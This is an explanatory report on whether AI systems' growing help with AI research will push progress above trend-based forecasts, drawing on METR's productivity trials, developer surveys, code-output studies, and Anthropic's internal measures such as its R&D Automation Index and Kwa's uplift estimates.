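# Whether AI-accelerated AI research will make forecasts of AI progress too low

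## How AI help with research could push progress above a trend

AI forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given ability. Many forecasters rely on trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast a quantity has grown over a few years and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. Because this doesn't require a theory of why the quantity grows, it takes little effort and is fairly robust, but the forecasts can be wrong if the causes of the growth change. An underprediction is a forecast that turns out lower, or later, than what happened.

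Human researchers did nearly all the work behind the trends that forecasters extend, but AI systems have begun to write code, run experiments and do other parts of the research that produces their successors. If this help makes AI improve faster than before, forecasts that assume the old rate will be too low.

Two measures of progress matter most here. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters,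 calls METR's fairly even trend line unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by a group of economists, describes both measures as common but flawed.

Forecasters extrapolate the time horizon from its doubling time and the ECI from its points gained per year, so the same acceleration produces errors of very different sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-hour horizon doubles every six months. The forecast for two years later is 16 hours. If progress runs one and a half times as fast, the doubling time falls to four months and the horizon reaches 64 hours, four times the forecast. With the same speedup, an index that rises by a fixed number of points a year would gain only 50% more points than forecast.

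### A past underprediction

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and others were specialists in these subjects. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and in September 2025 the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

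Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred, from the summary of findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

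| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four errors are probably not independent, since all four could have arisen because language models in general improved faster than the participants expected. The errors also do not discredit extrapolation. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule. Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low, either. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks related to AI research and somewhat too high on one.

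AI's help with research can explain little of why participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. As late as 2023, the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The progress that participants underestimated came from human researchers. A forecaster today could avoid their mistake, extend the measured trend, and still predict too little progress if AI speeds up research.

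### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads to this new kind of underprediction has five steps.

1. AI capability grew at its measured rate because its inputs grew: more researchers, better methods, and more compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train models, to run them and to test research ideas.
2. AI systems now add research labour of their own.
3. That addition grows faster than the older inputs did.
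4. Nothing else weakens enough to cancel it.
5. Capability therefore rises faster than its measured rate, and a forecast at that rate is too low.

In Cunningham and colleagues' account, human labour and existing AI capability together improve algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. One rough measure of these gains is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute then determine how capable the next models are, so an improvement in one generation of models helps to produce the next improvement.

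According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Even growth this fast adds little to the total while AI's share is tiny. For example, if a hypothetical workforce starts with 99 units of human labour, which stay constant, and one unit of AI labour, which doubles every year, the total grows by 1% in the first year and 39% in the seventh. Chan and colleagues write that if AI did all AI research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

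Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. Chan and colleagues list the forces that could cancel out the added labour: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Diminishing returns are especially important when extending a trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort because the easier discoveries come first. If AI research is similar, part of the growth in AI labour is needed to keep progress on trend, and only the rest can raise it above the trend.

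Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views on automation fell into two camps, and that each could explain away the other's evidence. People who expect acceleration see that AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and infer that it will be able to do the rest sooner. Sceptics answer that the tasks automated so far differ in kind from the rest because they are easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. In their view, AI speeds up some research activities, but the others limit overall progress. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie" scenario, in which progress becomes very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution that AI cannot yet make.

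### What a trend already contains

One objection is that adding a speedup from AI to the trend can count the same gain twice. Programmers were using AI during the recent part of every trend line, so the measured rate already includes any speed they gained.

The objection is correct, so the argument has to show that AI's help will grow, because a high but constant level of help doesn't push progress above the trend. If AI's help made progress 1.3 times as fast throughout the years of measurement, the trend already includes that factor, and a forecast based on the trend stays accurate as long as the factor stays at 1.3. If the factor rises to 1.6, progress will be about 23% faster than the trend, since 1.6 divided by 1.3 is about 1.23. Adding the full 60% to the trend would make the forecast too high.

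But AI's help was also growing during those years, so a critic could argue that the trend includes that growth too. This could be true in two ways, with opposite implications. The help may have been substantial and kept the trend steady by offsetting something that was weakening, such as the supply of easy discoveries. In that case, it must keep growing just to hold the trend, and progress would slow if that growth stalled. Or the help may have been so slight that even rapid growth had no visible effect. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.01 and later by 1.04, its contribution quadrupled but the pace rose by only 3%. Two more quadruplings would raise the multiplier to 1.16 and then 1.64, which would be clearly visible above the trend.

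A straight line fits both histories, so a forecaster needs a measure of AI's help that does not come from the trend to choose between them. The published measures differ considerably in what they count.

### Three speed-ups

The coding speed-up is how many times faster a programmer finishes a coding task with AI than without. Researcher uplift is how many times as much useful research one researcher produces with AI as without, given the same compute. The progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capability advances because of AI's help, after accounting for all other limits. Only the progress speed-up is directly relevant to a trend line, and it is usually the smallest of the three.

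Researcher uplift tends to be smaller than the coding speed-up because coding is only part of the job. Toner and colleagues separate engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, from scientific ones, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting unexpected results. If a ten-day project is split evenly between the two and AI makes the coding four times faster, the project takes six and a quarter days, and the researcher can complete 1.6 times as many projects. Even if coding became instant, the project would still take five days, so output could at most double. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain for the whole.

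The cap of two assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares them to left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones to match. Substitutes, such as butter and margarine, can replace each other. In research, coding and other work are partly substitutes. For example, someone who can get code written with almost no effort might run twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

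The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on how easily one input replaces another. In the model Kwa uses, researcher uplift *U* depends on σ, on the coding speed-up *g* and on β, the share of time that went to coding before AI:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to *U* = *g*^β. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally, and in this version AI helps only with code. With β = 1/2, which Kwa describes as roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, the formula gives these values.

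| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if coding is 4 times faster | Uplift if coding is 10 times faster | Uplift if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | no limit |

The ceiling is sensitive to the assumption and disappears once the inputs are flexible enough. In every row, the uplift from any finite coding speed-up stays below the ceiling.

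A large speed-up can also add little value, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project. If such a tool takes one hour to build instead of twenty, the coding is 20 times faster, but the researcher would never have spent twenty hours on it, and it may be worth little to the research. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use at work, defining value by what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

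AI also helps with reading, analysis and experimental design, which raises researcher uplift but not the coding speed-up. If AI ever became better at the science than at the engineering, researcher uplift could exceed the coding speed-up.

Compute limits how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. One researcher who works four times faster can perhaps borrow machines from slower colleagues, but when everybody works four times faster, they all have to wait for the same machines. Some of the delay is also unrelated to labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement has made a model better.

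In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post about a model from the AI company Anthropic, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how much a speed-up in labour would speed up AI progress. It supposes that a company's AI tools are worth as much as having every employee work four hours in each hour. Redwood Research guesses that progress in methods varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so four times the labour on the same compute would give about 2.15 times the progress in methods. Better methods account for perhaps two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs, which the extra labour does not affect, account for the other third. Overall progress would therefore be roughly 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). On the same assumptions, doubling the speed of AI progress would take a labour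 speed-up of about 5.3 times.

These exponents are one analyst's judgement. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, the same fourfold speed-up would make AI progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, so the size of the correction to a trend forecast depends heavily on the exponent.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how an acceleration would compare with a forecast. An index of AI capability has risen by 15 points a year, and a forecaster extends the trend to predict a gain of 45 points over the next three years. AI's help with research then grows. Relative to the help already in the trend, it multiplies progress by 1.0 in the first year, 1.3 in the second and 1.7 in the third. In one scenario, the other inputs remain as effective as before. In the other, their effect falls to 85% of its earlier level in the second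 year and 70% in the third, perhaps because compute grows more slowly or new methods become harder to find.

| Year | Forecast gain | Speed-up from AI's help | Gain if other inputs hold | Effect of other inputs if they weaken | Gain if other inputs weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.0 | 15 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.85 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.7 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 17.9 |
| Total | 45 | | 60 | | about 49 |

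If the other inputs hold, the index gains 60 points, a third more than the forecast 45, and reaches 45 about seven months early. If they weaken, it gains about 49 points and reaches 45 about three months early. An observer could easily attribute those four extra points to noise in the benchmarks or to one unusually good model.

AI helps exactly as much in the weaker case as in the other, but the acceleration is hard to see because the other inputs decline. Without any growth in AI's help, the gain would have been only 38 points. That growth added 11, bringing the gain to 49. The forecaster who predicted 45 was nearly right because they missed both the growth in AI's help and the decline in the other inputs, and the two errors almost cancelled.

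## METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers

Timing people as they work with and without AI is one way to measure how much it helps without relying on a trend line. METR did this with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. The models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. But the programmers also thought they were working much faster than they were, which affects how to interpret many later measurements.

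### The randomized trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

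Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two models from Anthropic. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed.

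Earlier experiments found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on artificial exercises. Other studies looked at real work but measured lines of code or the number of changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by using real tasks that the developers defined before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside specialists, 34 economists predicted a 39% saving and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

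The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the time that tasks actually took, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect that time.

Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about each project.

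Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and a common objection is that inexperience with the tools explains the slowdown. However, those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether inexperience contributed. They also warn against generalising, because the same tools might greatly help people who are starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code.

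### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data did not reliably measure AI's effect on developers' speed.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

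For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial, AI speeds up only one of the remaining seven tasks, and the measured saving is about 7%.

Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder. By late 2025 many developers used agents, AI systems that carry out a whole coding job with little supervision, and some ran several at once. A developer who works on a second task while an agent finishes the first can't easily say how many hours each took. Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

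METR (2026) published the raw estimates anyway. The table lists them with the results and beliefs from the first trial, with each change in time converted into a coding speed-up. The ranges are confidence intervals, which show roughly what effect sizes are consistent with the data.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Coding speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 1.3 |
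| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Measured, late 2025, original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.9 to 1.2) |

Both late-2025 ranges are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were those that stood to gain most. In February 2026 it judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on the same trial but is a little firmer, describing the recent acceleration as material.

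In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. To estimate the effect of missing tasks, TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the biggest gainers in the sample, which raised the overall figure to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high number, but no adjustment of this kind can account for jobs unlike any that developers submitted, such as one that AI shortens from twenty hours to two.

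METR has since tried other methods. In an exploratory exercise, METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding sessions, but the transcripts came from only seven of its own staff, using one tool, in a single month. It has also asked people directly.

### What workers say about their own speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

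METR was surprised that the gap between the two measures wasn't wider. It had expected a higher speed figure, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand, like the dependency-drawing tool in Kwa's example. Even a few such jobs can inflate the figure. In METR's illustration, an academic spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. This produces a speed-up of 3.9 times, even if AI speeds up nothing else.

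There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual habits or opinions. The answers to two of the questions about value should have been nearly the same, but they differed noticeably. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

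METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. This may be because they do a different kind of work, but METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates. In that trial, developers' estimates of the time AI saved them were too high by about 40 percentage points. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when the true figure was 0.84, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether people in 2026 overstated theirs by the same factor, but if they did, a reported doubling would really be a gain of about a third, and a reported 1.4 would be no gain at all.

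The survey is more useful as evidence of how AI's effect changed than of how large it was. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If they exaggerated all three figures by the same proportion, the ratios between them are still correct, and the multiplier grew by about half in the first year. However, respondents had to recall the 2025 figure a year later, and it is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting when AI was slowing them down.

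### Records of finished work

Company and public records of code avoid some of these problems, because programmers don't have to give up AI or estimate their own speed. But programmers choose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between those who adopt it and those who don't.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

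The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, and the share that the company merged fell only slightly. Other things also changed at the company during that time, so to isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output. Simpler estimates that treat adoption as a single step range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, so it is much clearer that AI increased output than by how much.

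Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. He and colleagues suggest that this delay may partly explain why studies disagree, because short studies capture only the initial gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. METR's 2025 trial took place entirely in large, mature projects.

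It would help forecasters to know whether output kept rising because developers learned to use the tools or because the models improved. Gains from learning eventually level off, but better models could keep raising output. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects but couldn't, because developers were using AI more heavily as each new model arrived.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this is a crude test of quality and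 would miss problems that take years to appear.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because this company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much wider group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and tracked output at each stage from writing code to releasing software. The table shows how output changed for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

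| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the same value applied in Kwa's formula for researcher uplift, and coding took half of a researcher's time, a fourfold coding speed-up would multiply output by about 1.7, and even instant coding would multiply it by only 2.5.

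Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and counting releases would miss any increase in how much each release contains.

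### From ordinary programming to AI research

METR's newest measurement comes closer to AI research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note from November, describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

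This design avoids the problems that ruined the second trial, because everyone has AI and nobody chooses the task. It can't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI. But a forecaster who already has a trend line mainly needs to know how fast AI's help is growing, and comparing an older model with a newer one gives evidence of that. The main weakness is that the pilot covers one task with an easily measured goal, and sceptics of acceleration already accept that AI improves quickly on such tasks.

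AI researchers might gain more than the programmers in these studies. Much of their code is new, and a script for a single experiment doesn't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old public project. They also don't need to find customers for what they write. But somebody has to decide which experiments to run and interpret the results, and this could hold up research as review held up the software company. Experiments also need compute, which ordinary programming hardly uses.

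The gap between felt and measured gains seems to exist inside AI companies too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its models' benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures measure different things. They come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even so, a forecaster who took the staff's answers as the speed of AI progress would greatly overestimate that speed.

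The choice of measure makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose AI gives researchers 1.3 to 1.5 times as much useful labour, which is about the gain that Demirer and colleagues found in releases and He and colleagues found in pull requests. On Redwood Research's central guess about how labour affects progress, AI capability would then advance 1.10 to 1.17 times as fast as without AI. For an index that would otherwise rise by 15 points a year, this adds about 1.5 to 2.5 points a year, some of which a recently measured trend line would already include. The threefold speed that METR's survey respondents reported would add about eight points a year.

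## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about AI in their own research

METR's trials mostly tested ordinary programming, but a forecast of AI progress depends on how much AI helps the people who build it. Outsiders know about this mainly from figures that AI companies choose to publish, and Anthropic has published the most. Its figures come from its own staff and records, and it used its own models to measure some of them. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic let it publish only part of what it saw.

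### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines that went into production software and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

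*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code similar to Anthropic's. "Co-wrote" is a looser standard than Anthropic's, because it could include a file in which AI wrote only a few lines. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, but that is a goal rather than a measurement.

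AI's share of the code shows how people work but not how fast, since a programmer could have an agent write every line, spend hours correcting it, and finish no sooner than before. The amount of code per person is more informative. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed about the same from 2021 through 2024, began to climb in 2025, and was eight times the earlier level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

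Anthropic says the eightfold figure describes its typical engineer, but Kwa points out that it is an average, calculated by dividing all the code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase.

Together, the two figures imply that an engineer's output excluding Claude's code is larger than their entire output before AI. If Claude wrote 80% of eight units of code, the remaining 20% is 1.6 units, compared with one unit before. People are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than they did in 2024, so the remainder probably includes a lot of automatically generated code, and code by Claude that Anthropic's tracking missed. Anthropic mentions both and therefore regards its 80% as conservative.

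### Staff estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output when using Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the low-value extra work that inflated answers in METR's survey.

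Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have considered the definition carefully, and Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's study did in early 2025, the fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold.

METR has been more critical of these surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. According to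 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

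Of the work Anthropic measured, Claude led less than 1% in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on the company's most heavily used internal platform.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

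The index describes how people and AI divide the work, so estimating a speedup from it requires further assumptions. If the 26% refers to hours that people used to spend, and Claude has cut those hours to zero while helping with nothing else, staff could complete about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead. It could also be lower, because some of the work Claude leads would not otherwise exist. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic presents them as work that nobody would have done by hand.

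An index with fixed levels can jump even when the underlying change is gradual, so the speed of the rise may be misleading. If Claude was already close to leading many similar tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all from AL3 to AL4 by August. A forecaster might otherwise give the speed more weight than the level, since only growth in AI's help pushes progress above a trend.

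### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold increase in code to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. He treats research output *Y* as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else a researcher produces, *O*, such as ideas, experiments and written results. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function,

*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β)

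where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so *O* stays the same. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, researcher uplift is then *U* = *M*^β. With half of research time spent on coding and eight times the code, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This version fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. When only the coding speed-up was known, the uplift from a tenfold speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 5.5, depending on that elasticity. The amount of code people produce is more informative than their speed because it also depends on how much time they choose to spend coding.

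If code and other work are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, faster coding soon gives researchers more code than they can use. They shift time to other work, and coding falls from half of their day to 17%. To produce eight times the code in a third of the time, they must code about 23 times as fast. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers write code wherever it can replace other work, and coding rises to 83% of their day. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The overall speed-up in research is about the same in both cases.

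Kwa expresses this as a second equation, *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1), where *g* is the coding speed-up and σ is the elasticity of substitution. This equation and the earlier formula for *U* give the following values when the amount of code increases eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up required | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
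| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is this stable partly because the increase happens to be about eightfold. For elasticities near 1, raising σ by a small amount Δ changes the logarithm of *U* by roughly

β(1−β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × Δ

The bracket is zero when *M* is *e*² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when *M* is 8. The method will become less reliable if code output keeps growing. With thirty times the code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2.

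The estimate is also much more sensitive to β, the share of research time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets β at 50% but says this is substantially uncertain. Eight times the code gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

Kwa argues that the eightfold increase rules out very low elasticities. If code and other work had to be in fixed proportions, code output, like research output, could at most have doubled. At an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending 3.5% of their time on code, which he finds implausibly low. This conflicts with the value of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and the human effort that follows it. The conflict may arise because their study covered different people and different work, but it could also mean that Anthropic's useful code increased much less than eightfold.

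AI probably doesn't speed up all code equally, so Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of that for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in lines requires speed-ups of 9.4 for low-stakes code and 2.1 for high-stakes code. If it took up 30%, the speed-ups are 44.9 and 3.6. Because many of the additional lines are low-stakes, the total value of the code rises by a factor of only about 5.4 in the first case and 7.1 in the second. Researcher uplift falls to 2.33 and 2.66.

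### What the extra lines are worth

All of these estimates assume that a line of code today does as much as a line did before 2025, but AI may use more lines for the same job. Kwa checked this with data from METR's early-2025 trial, using the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data were consistent with a factor from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code became wordier by the same 1.83 factor, the company is producing about 4.4 times as much as before instead of eight times. If gains also vary across kinds of code, researcher uplift would be 1.84 to 2.08.

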